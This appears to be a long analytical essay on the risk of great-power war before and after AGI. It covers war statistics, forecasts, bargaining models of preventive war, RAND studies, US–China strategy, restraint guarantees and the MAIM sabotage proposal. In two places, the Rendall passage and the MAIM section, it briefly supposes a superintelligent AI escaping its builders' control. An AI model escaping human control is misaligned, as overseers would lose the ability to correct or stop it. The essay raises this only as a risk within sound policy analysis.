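The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that almost every kind of violence, including war, has declined over the long run. He measures deaths as a share of the population at the time. By that measure the Second World War, which killed about 3 percent of humanity, was less deadly than the conquests of Genghis Khan, which may have killed 9.5 percent. Pinker's case rests as much on the reasons for the decline as on the counts. Democracies, for instance, almost never fight one another, and according to 80,000 Hours they made up under 10 percent of the world's countries in 1945 and make up about half today. Trade has also made war more costly, and the value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014.

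Dividing war deaths by population is useful for estimating how likely a person is to die in a war. Clauset objects to it as a measure of how warlike states are, because it assumes that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become more violent. The world's population has grown so much in two centuries that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars have not changed. Deaths per capita also have no bearing on whether a great-power war will break out.

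The political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured war in many ways for his book *Only the Dead* (2019) and told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that he found no long-term decline by any measure he tried. He also found that the chance of a small war growing into a very large one has not fallen. If people keep fighting 50 wars a century, he estimates a 13 percent chance of one in which battle deaths exceed 1 percent of the world's population. Today that would mean more than 80 million soldiers killed, about five times as many as in the Second World War.

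Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied two thousand years of conflicts. Because ancient death tolls are unreliable, they adjusted for reporting errors and concentrated on conflicts with more than 50,000 victims. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, reports their conclusions that the chance of a large conflict doesn't depend on how long ago the last one occurred, and that the risk has not been decreasing. They think people underestimate this risk by looking at changes in the yearly average, because an average taken over a calm period leaves out the rare enormous wars. The distribution of death tolls they found has such a heavy tail that the expected number of deaths is infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore cap the distribution at the world's population,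 which makes the average finite but still very hard to estimate.

The long absence of a major war is some evidence against a constant risk, though far from proof. Clare calculates in *How likely is World War III?* (2022) that a constant risk would have given only a 21 percent chance of going this long without one. Cirillo's claim in *Forecasting* (2020) that a relative peace of a few decades "means nothing statistically" therefore seems too strong. Braumoeller, Clauset, Cirillo and Taleb show that the record fits an unchanged risk, but it also fits a moderate decline. Choosing between the two depends mostly on how strongly one believes that factors such as trade, democracy and nuclear deterrence have reduced the risk. Technology may also have made great-power war both rarer and deadlier, which would leave the overall danger unclear.

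### From a yearly rate to a probability

Suppose that great-power wars start at an average rate of λ per year, and that this rate stays constant. The chance of at least one war in *T* years is then

*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*T*)

The world avoids war for *T* years only if no war starts in any short interval of that period. Multiplying the chances of getting through each interval without a war starting gives exp(−λ*T*), the chance of no war in *T* years. The chance of at least one war is therefore 1 − exp(−λ*T*).

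At a rate of 0.5 percent a year over 25 years, λ*T* is 0.005 × 25 = 0.125, and *P* is about 12 percent. That rate is close to the one implied by Clauset's 43 percent per century, although his figure covers wars of a certain size and doesn't require great powers to be on both sides.

If the rate changes over time, the rate for each stretch is multiplied by its length in years, and the results are added. For example, if the development of advanced AI raises the rate to 2 percent in five of the 25 years, the total is 20 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.2, and *P* rises to about 18 percent. Half of that total comes from the five more dangerous years. If the rate in those years were 10 percent, *P* would be about 45 percent.

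Nobody has measured the rate for an AI transition, so the 2 percent is only an illustration. The example also assumes that the transition will happen within the 25 years. If the chance of that is even, the answer falls to about 15 percent. The example further assumes that the risk returns to normal afterwards, but it might stay high among frightened rivals or fall almost to zero under a singleton. The formula also leaves out how leaders react to events. A near miss may make them more careful for a decade, as the Cuban missile crisis arguably did, or it may start an arms build-up that outlasts the crisis. *P* covers every war that meets the definition, so a border war with 1,000 dead counts the same as a nuclear exchange.

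### Estimates that rest on judgement

Clare explains his estimates the most fully. He starts from historical studies that find about two "general wars" per century over the past 500 years, or a 2 percent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of another before 2100 would be about 80 percent. He lowers this to 45 percent to account for the possibility that such wars have become less likely.

A simplified calculation shows how such an adjustment works. Suppose someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that the yearly risk would stay at 2 percent or drop to 0.5 percent. The chance of eighty years of peace was 20 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. After seeing those years, this person should give the lower risk a probability of about 77 percent. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance of a war in the next 77 years is 43 percent, close to Clare's figure. Someone who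 had thought the risk could drop to 0.1 percent would get a lower answer, and we cannot tell from the record which starting assumption is right.

For the period before 2050, Clare's calculation gives 22 percent, although a strictly constant rate would give 19. His overall forecast for the same period is about 30 percent, but it includes much smaller wars than those counted in the studies behind his 2 percent figure. In his forecast, a war needs only 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. One of the earlier studies, by the political scientist Jack Levy, required at least two-thirds of the great powers to take part. Under Clare's definition, the long peace contains two great-power wars, because American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 and China fought India in 1962. Clare considers anything from 10 to 50 percent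 reasonable for the coming decades.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead estimated that about a tenth of the total risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. He put the total risk at one in six over the next century, so by his estimates great-power war accounts for somewhat more than one percentage point. This measures how much such a war would matter, but it isn't enough to calculate the chance of one. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), relied largely on the Metaculus forecast at the time, a little under one in four for a world war by 2050. He pointed out that if the yearly risk stayed the same, a world war by 2100 would be more likely than not.

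The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants tried to persuade one another before giving final answers, but the two groups still disagreed after several months of argument. The results closest to this topic are for nuclear catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median nuclear expert gave it an 8 percent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 4 percent. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100, against 9 percent for the median superforecaster.

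Metaculus has the most forecasters. About 3,300 had answered its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* by September 2026, when the forecast was 22 percent. To count, a war must kill at least 10 million people and involve countries with more than 30 percent of the world's economy or more than half its population. According to Mantic's *When will World War Three start?*, a country is involved if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 combat deaths. A war between the United States and China that killed two million people would be too small to count. The forecast was 20 percent in March 2023 and 31 percent in late 2024, which is a lot of movement for a question about a 25-year period.

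*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy think tank, found that more than 40 percent of the strategists and foresight specialists surveyed expected a world war within ten years. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) had reported 40 percent. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of the probability of war. If every respondent put the chance at 45 percent, nobody would expect a war and the result would be zero, but if they all put it at 55 percent, the result would be 100 percent.

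The sample is also narrow. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) reports that 231 of the 447 respondents were American citizens and about three-quarters were men. IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* (2026) adds that they chose whether to take part, and people worried about war may be more inclined to answer. Their answers resemble those of the general public. Cyprus Mail's *The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (2026) describes polls in which 46 percent of Americans and 40 percent of Germans thought a world war likely within only five years.

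| Source | What counts | Date and respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with the US, China, Russia or India on each side, before 2050 | Clare alone | About 30 percent |
| Metaculus, as given by 80,000 Hours | Any two of the ten largest military spenders at war | March 2023 | Even chance by 2048 |
| Metaculus | World war with at least 10 million dead, before 2050 | September 2026, about 3,300 forecasters | 22 percent |
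| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 percent of humanity within five years, by 2050 | 2022, 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts | 1.8 percent (superforecasters), 3.4 percent (experts) |
| Aylward and colleagues | War on several fronts among great powers, by 2036 | November–December 2025, 447 respondents | Over 40 percent of respondents expect it |

### Forecasts that assume AGI

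Very few forecasts cover the chance of a great-power war if AGI arrived. The most direct is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, where 36 forecasters gave a median of 10 percent in 2024. The spread around the median that December was 3 to 20 percent. By November 2025, 60 people had forecast and the estimate was 8 percent, as listed beside a related question by the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024).

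At about the same time, forecasters gave a 22 percent chance of a world war before 2050. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about 5 percent for any five-year period. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that a world war is about one and a half times as likely in the five years after AGI as in an average five-year period. However, sixty people is a very small group for so large a question. The two questions may also define a world war differently, and the phrase "will there have been" could include a war fought before AGI arrived.

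Another question, Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence*, covers the chance that neither AGI nor a large worldwide war will come before 2050. In 2024, the median estimate from 89 forecasters was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent, so some estimates were much higher than most. The low median might only mean that most forecasters expected AGI well before 2050, and it doesn't show whether they thought AGI would make war more likely.

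Surveys of foreign policy experts don't fill the gap. In the Atlantic Council survey, 58 percent of respondents expected AGI by 2036, but the headline results don't show whether the same respondents expected a world war. The expert questionnaire for the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order* comes closer. It asks experts to rank four futures from most to least stabilising. The futures differ in how concentrated AI capability is and how well governments coordinate its governance. The ranking can show which future experts fear most, but it doesn't give a probability of war in any of them.

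### Why the numbers are uncertain

Levy counted ten general wars in 500 years, or two per century. Even if the underlying rate was constant, ten wars would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one to nearly four per century. That range doesn't account for the possibility that the age of sail is a poor guide to the present. Clare found that seven studies of the same period averaged only 1.5 per century, partly because the scholars disagreed about which wars to include.

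Definitions affect the estimates just as much. In March 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave a 50 percent chance of a great-power war by 2048, but only a 20 percent chance of a world war by 2050. These forecasts are compatible because the great-power question counted a war between any two of the ten largest military spenders, and a few hundred casualties could be enough. That top ten can also include countries that few people would call great powers, such as Ukraine in 2023.

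Forecasts for particular pairs of countries are hard to combine. In June 2023 Metaculus gave a 17 percent chance of war between the United States and China before 2035 and 19 percent for China and India. The chance of at least one of these wars would be 33 percent if they were independent, but only 19 percent if a war between the United States and China always brought in India as well. Forecasts for Taiwan overlap with the one for the United States and China, since a war between those two would most likely begin over the island.

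The estimates also depend on one another. MacAskill used Metaculus, Clare checked his calculation against it, and Metaculus forecasters can read both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Clare also considered a survey of 50 unnamed experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, which gave a 10 percent chance of war between the United States and China within 20 years. He gave it little weight because the organisers did not publish the experts' track records or exact criteria for what would count as a war.

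A forecaster's record on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented technology. *Improving judgments of existential risk* illustrates this with an imagined great-power war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. Forecasters in tournaments could predict the events leading up to it, check their predictions within months and learn from their mistakes. But nobody can build up a record of predicting what happens after AGI. The nearest comparison is the atomic bomb. A statistician in 1945 could not have learned from Richardson's list of wars whether the bomb would make great-power war more or less frequent, and scholars still disagree about how much of the peace since then the bomb explains.

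General forecasts already include some of the risk from AI. Metaculus lists the approach of AGI among the main factors that raise the chance of a world war before 2050, so adding a separate amount for AI to its 22 percent estimate would count part of that risk twice.

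## Preventive war against a rival close to superintelligence

Forecasters haven't settled whether the approach of AGI would make great-power war more likely. The main theoretical reason to think it would is that a state that sees a rival about to pull far ahead may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The strength of this motive depends mostly on what its leaders believe about the coming shift in power and on how much a war would harm them.

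### Why a declining state might attack

Fearon's basic model has one round of bargaining between states of fixed strength, so it can't represent a preventive war, which requires at least two periods and a change in strength between them. Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war in the first period with probability 0.7, but a war in the second with probability only 0.2, because B is growing stronger. Whoever wins a war in the first period takes the whole prize in both. A war in either period would reduce A's total payoff by 0.1.

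In the second period, fighting would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A, so B will offer A a share of only about 0.1. Even if B offers the whole prize in the first period, peace is worth only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to A. War in the first period is worth 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3, so A attacks.

War leaves both states worse off than a deal could. If war also costs B 0.1, it is worth 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B. Suppose B instead gave A the whole prize today and promised A 0.35 in the second period. A would get 1.35 and B 0.65, so both would do better than by fighting. But once B is strong, it can keep 0.9 for itself, so A doesn't believe the promise. This is Fearon's commitment problem, so better intelligence would not prevent the war.

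A smaller decline leaves room for a deal. If A's chance of winning later is 0.6 instead of 0.2, it can still extract 0.5 in the second period, so peace can be worth up to 1.5 to A, and B only has to give A a little more than 0.8 today. The most B can do to compensate A in advance is hand over the whole prize today, which gives A 0.3 more than the 0.7 it could expect from fighting for it. That is enough to offset a fall of 0.1 in A's later odds, but not a fall of 0.5.

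Powell (2006) traced several kinds of bargaining failure to this mechanism. The danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power, because a rising state can compensate its rival for a slow shift through a series of small concessions. The speed of AI progress therefore matters a great deal. If AI strengthened one state over thirty years, its rivals could adjust their bargains along the way, but if an intelligence explosion did so in one year, perhaps no concession made beforehand would be large enough.

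The motive for preventive war also grows when the stakes extend further into the future. If the prize is available in each of ten periods instead of two, and B's advantage lasts through the final nine, war today is worth 7 − 0.1 = 6.9 to A, while peace is worth at most 1 + (9 × 0.2 − 0.1) = 2.7. Leaders who thought the winner of an AI race would stay ahead permanently would see their choice as something like this longer version.

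### What high costs and doubt change

In the two-period example, with odds of 0.7 now and 0.2 later, a more destructive war at first does nothing to protect B.

| Cost of war to A | War today | Best possible peace | A's gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

Until the cost of war reaches 0.2, each increase makes attacking today less attractive to A but weakens its later threats by the same amount. Above 0.2, A would lose more than it could gain by fighting in the second period, so it has no threat and gets nothing in that period. Further increases only make attacking today less attractive, and above 0.4 war is no longer worthwhile for A.

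In most disputes, nuclear weapons raise the expected losses from war far above the level at which attacking stops being worthwhile. A state that expects nuclear retaliation against its cities has little reason to attack, even if it will have to accept very poor terms later. But that level rises with the stakes, and in the ten-period version it is 6 rather than 0.4. Leaders who expected permanent subjection might therefore accept a risk of nuclear war that they would never accept over a border. Deterrence also lasts only as long as both sides believe in retaliation, and a state that expected its rival's AI to disarm it would have a further reason to act early.

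Doubt about whether the shift in power will happen favours peace. Suppose war costs 0.1 and A's odds will stay at 0.7 if B's rise fails, so that A could extract 0.6 in the second period. If A thinks B's rise is 50 percent likely, it expects to get 0.35 in that period. Peace is then worth 1.35 to A if B concedes everything today, slightly more than war. Even with that concession, A attacks if it thinks the chance of B's rise is above 60 percent. So a government that thinks a rival's AI might shift the balance of power may behave very differently from one that is convinced it will.

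### The four variables of Burdette and Demelash

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), applies this reasoning to AI most fully. They assume fast progress towards AGI and ask what would follow politically. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*).

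The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. The danger is greatest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first state to build it will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as electricity did, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

The value of a preventive attack also depends on how effective it would be. In the example above, war was decisive, but a strike on an AI project might only delay it. Suppose a strike has a 40 percent chance of preventing B's rise. Success would leave A with 0.6 rather than 0.1 in the second period, so the strike is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to A before costs. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres partly because a strike is less likely to succeed, and so less tempting, if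 AGI doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

The third variable is how much A would lose by attacking, including the risk of escalation. If A loses 0.05 from the strike itself, it has 0.15 left to gain. If A would lose ten times the value of the prize in a nuclear war, a chance of escalation above 1.5 percent wipes out that gain. Deniable methods with low losses for A, such as cyberattacks, look more attractive on this count, but they may also do less damage to the rival.

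The last variable is whether leaders think the rival will inevitably either fight them or make extreme demands once it is stronger. A declining state fears a shift in power only if it expects the rival to use its new strength against it. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without fighting, partly because British leaders had come to regard war between the two countries as very unlikely.

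Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, because so many beliefs would have to coincide. According to the passage Clark quotes, leaders would have to expect a decisive and irreversible shift that left them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without setting off a general war that might destroy them anyway. These beliefs are hard to hold together, because an enemy bent on destroying them is also the kind most likely to escalate.

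They also found that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely than an attack to prevent one. This reverses the common picture, in which a desperate state that is behind attacks the leader. The two-period example gives their finding some support. A state with only a 0.4 chance of winning today gets at most 0.8 from war, and its rival can offer it 1 today, so it would do better to accept a deal however weak it will become. Only a state with a better than even chance today has a motive to attack. A state that held AGI would also have seen what the technology can do, while a state that is behind would have to guess. In the ten-period version, however, even a state with a 0.4 chance can gain by attacking, because it would lose more over a long period of weakness than its rival can offer in one period. A state that is behind is therefore dangerous mainly if it believes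 the leader will stay ahead.

### Preventive wars that governments considered and declined

The low estimate has some historical support, since governments have often considered preventive war and usually rejected it. In 1887 German generals pressed for a war with Russia before its army and railways improved. Bismarck, who had earlier compared preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death, refused. His successors were more willing to accept a war with Russia in 1914, and many historians think this was partly because they expected to be weaker a few years later.

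After the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, some American officials wanted to attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech. NSC-68, the administration's secret strategy review from that spring, had already rejected the idea, arguing that a nuclear attack was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender and that most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In 1953 Eisenhower still wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but by early 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

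China's nuclear programme led both the United States and the Soviet Union to consider striking it. In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about preventing a Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied whether to strike alone. A State Department analysis concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of a strike, and in September 1964 Johnson's advisers recommended letting the test go ahead. China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would respond to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union didn't strike, and historians disagree about how serious its leaders were.

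In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Its military advisers warned that a war on the peninsula could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Negotiators agreed to a freeze that October. It lasted about eight years, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

These decisions fit the four variables fairly well. American officials thought the shift in power was modest in the Chinese case, doubted that force would work in the Soviet case, and feared the losses a war would bring in the Korean one. Governments that did attack mostly chose states without nuclear weapons, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. After the attacks of September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they could attack, according to the preface of a 2006 RAND study of such strategies. The United States invaded Iraq in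 2003.

Still, the past cases offer limited reassurance about AI. A Soviet or Chinese arsenal could at most make the United States vulnerable, and American leaders could live with that because they could still retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would leave the losing side unable to do so. Japan's position in 1941 may be a closer comparison. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller cites Japan as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel a similar desperation.

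### Why beliefs may change late

Rendall and colleagues accept many of the reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if everyone could see that the rival's leading AI systems were in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

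Both papers therefore describe much the same mechanism. The danger depends mostly on how long leaders remain sceptical. If they are persuaded only when the evidence becomes overwhelming, governments could move from indifference to alarm within months, when there is least time to negotiate.

Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligent AI might escape the control of the state that built it, a danger the two-period example leaves out. So a rival would have reason for fear even if it trusted the other government completely, because that government could not guarantee what its AI would do. But Rendall and colleagues also think AGI might help states make binding commitments and monitor arms agreements, which would directly address the cause of the problem. Rivals would have to trust these tools before power shifted, though, and the state they feared would probably be the one that built them.

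In her chapter of the RAND volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI rather than in its arrival. States can count missiles, but they can't easily see a rival's datasets, code and private computing clusters. When they can't tell whether a new capability is defensive, they assume the worst, and striking early can become rational. She therefore thinks a faster move to AGI could be safer if governments and rival companies can follow it through published evaluations, estimates of computing power and similar signs. AGI might later help leaders predict how an adversary would interpret their actions.

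Kreps's argument is persuasive for wars that begin in misjudgement, but much less so for preventive war, which in the two-period example happens even though both sides know everything. Clearer information would calm a state that had exaggerated its rival's progress but alarm one that had underestimated it, perhaps raising its estimate of the rival's rise from 40 percent to 80. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so that slow development would mean decades of ambiguity. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who wrote another chapter, expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He sees speed itself as a danger because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

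Mueller puts more weight on what leaders believe than on speed or capability. Leaders might attack if they feared that a rival was about to use AI to disarm them, even if no AI could ever disarm a nuclear power. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Deterrence has prevented most other wars, and he sees no obvious reason for it to fail over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Large attacks would be the easiest to deter because their consequences are obvious. He worries more about small attacks that the attacker could deny, since a limited strike can grow into a war.

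There is a little experimental evidence that beliefs about AGI affect how forcefully people want to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. The participants would not have to live with the results of their advice, so the exercises can't show what a president would do.

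Clark notes that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make preventive attacks more likely, though keeping them ignorant seems crazy to most people. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is insecure. He concedes that the American government has limited influence over this, because AI companies want to attract investment and so have strong incentives to oversell.

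### Do Chinese leaders think they are in a race?

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. He says their goal is not to reach AGI first, although American writers often assume it is. He cites the 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to bring AI into many sectors. The Chinese programme that he compares to the Manhattan Project is meant to make the country largely self-sufficient in semiconductors.

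Spending supports the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. However, some of this gap reflects American export controls and scarce capital rather than a lack of ambition. Chan also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and that China's security agencies have long wanted AI for military use.

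RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes a more competitive situation, in which global AI leadership is a strategic imperative for both Beijing and Washington and leading companies in both countries are racing to AGI. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a government can seek AI leadership through factories and robots while some of its companies pursue AGI. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. However, most of this evidence consists of outside analysts' readings of plans and investment, and published plans would be unlikely to reveal what Chinese leaders fear.

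Whether China is racing also matters for American policy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that the case for a race assumes that another actor is racing or soon will be. If China isn't, the United States has no urgent need to race. They add that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage. If the United States races because it misjudges China, it could give Chinese leaders the fear they currently lack.

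A state may consider an attack even if it isn't racing to build AGI, and a government that has ignored AGI may have the most to fear once it starts to take it seriously. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the American think tank IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely, because its intelligence services are capable and face few obstacles. If American superintelligence would disempower China, Chinese leaders would probably find out. But IAPS also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts persisted while the models kept improving, China might recognise the danger only after the American lead had become very large.

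Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to see the United States reach AGI first. They could steal the results and hope to put them to better use, or they might doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private company. If they planned to steal the results, an attack would be counterproductive because it would destroy the research they meant to copy. That plan makes sense only if they believe that reaching AGI first would not give the United States a lasting advantage.

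Chinese analysts may also overestimate the American government's control over the country's companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research on how the Chinese military understood AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A breakthrough by an American company could therefore alarm Beijing even if the American government had no part in it and no plan for using it.

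### Can the leading state promise restraint?

Patell and Guest look for a way to make the rising state's promise believable. They focus on the United States because it might obtain powerful AI well before anyone else. They define "trampling" as using an AI-enabled decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to do so even if it would be easy. In the two-period example, if A keeps 0.7 of the prize today, B has to convince A that A will still get at least 0.6 tomorrow.

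States usually support such promises with costly signals, meaning actions with drawbacks that a state would accept only if it meant what it said. Mobilising troops in a crisis, for example, shows the other side that the state is resolved. It also changes the state's incentives, since the state is now better prepared to fight. A signal of restraint could likewise inform China about American intentions, or change American incentives so that the United States would no longer benefit from trampling.

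Powerful AI makes both harder, for reasons Patell and Guest divide into two problems. In the power-shift problem, a signal sent today has to remain convincing even if the United States becomes far stronger. A government that respects its neighbours while they can hurt it may behave differently once they can't. A financial penalty that looks enormous today could become trivial after explosive economic growth. An aggressive government could also imitate a restrained one, accept whatever losses the signal required and wait, because the eventual gain would be so large.

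The type-shift problem is that a government may change after it has shown restraint. Elections bring in new people, and people in power change their aims. Standard models of signalling assume instead that a state's character is fixed, so others can rely on its restraint once it has shown it. A Chinese leader might fully believe the current US president and still worry about the next one. He might also expect the prospect of dominance to corrupt whoever holds office, especially since it would bring more power than any government has ever had.

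A public pledge illustrates both difficulties. An American president could vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. Political scientists call this "tying hands", because a leader who breaks the promise is punished later. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited. Other states normally punish promise-breakers in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. To deter an aggressive government, the penalty would have to exceed everything it thought it could gain.

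Patell and Guest also consider signals whose costs a state has already paid, will pay over time, or pays upfront but can later reduce. Costs that only convey information do little against a patient aggressor. Costs that change incentives look more promising, but they are technically difficult and might have to be too large for any government to accept.

Foreclosure guarantees are actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its rivals, even if it later wanted to. They avoid the type-shift problem because a later president couldn't easily reverse them. The possible measures they list include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for AI models, building hardware that keeps AI from acquiring certain capabilities, changing the rules on war powers and, more speculatively, escrow arrangements and safeguards that degrade automatically. The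 harder a guarantee is to reverse, the more power the United States would have to give up before knowing what that power was worth.

Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint could reassure an adversary who was certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and meant to use it. Real adversaries would have doubts, perhaps about whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, or whether it would use it against them. If A thought each of these 70 percent likely, and independent of the others, it would put the chance of all three at 34 percent, well below the 60 percent at which A attacked when B conceded everything it could. Each would have to seem about 85 percent likely for the combined chance to pass 60 percent. A modest gain in trust could therefore prevent a war without permanently settling doubts about American intentions.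 If the advantage would only be temporary, the promise of restraint wouldn't have to last forever either.

Patell and Guest answer the objection that this would be a concession to adversaries by arguing that a preventive war would be terrible for the United States too, even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war. Patell and Guest also recognise that companies rather than the government are building the most capable AI. But the government can buy such systems, and in 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Chinese leaders would probably want any guarantee to cover the companies as well.

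Restraint is one of several ways to weaken the motive for an attack. Mueller groups the options into protecting AI projects so that attacks would fail, threatening retaliation so that attacking would do the attacker too much harm, and reassuring rivals so that they would prefer peace. These approaches can conflict. Hardening data centres discourages an attack, but leaving them exposed might reassure a rival that it could still act if it had to. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but also make it better armed. The MAIM proposal relies on threats of sabotage, while *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative.

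Resilience probably has the fewest drawbacks. Backup sites and better tools for identifying a hidden attacker threaten nobody, although they cost money and slow AI development somewhat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would center American policy on resilience and the ability to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could get through the arrival of AGI safely whoever develops it first. If both powers could do this, each would have less to fear from coming second. But a state's measures against a rival's new weapons may look to the rival like preparation for an attack.

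## Sabotage and strikes on AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to stop it without starting a full-scale war. It could spy on the project, interfere with its computers or, at the extreme, bomb the buildings that house them. Such an attack might kill few people or none. The danger is that the rival would retaliate and neither government would know how to keep the conflict from escalating.

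### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known theory of these attacks comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get superintelligence for itself alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so it has less reason to try.

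The attempt to build the AI triggers the sabotage, before anyone has used the AI as a weapon. If the project succeeds and its government stays in control, other states face a power that could dominate them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes a comparison of their position to that of the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. If the government loses control of the AI, its rivals are in danger too. Either way, they have a reason to act early. A declining state has the same motive for preventive war, but an AI project is a much smaller target.

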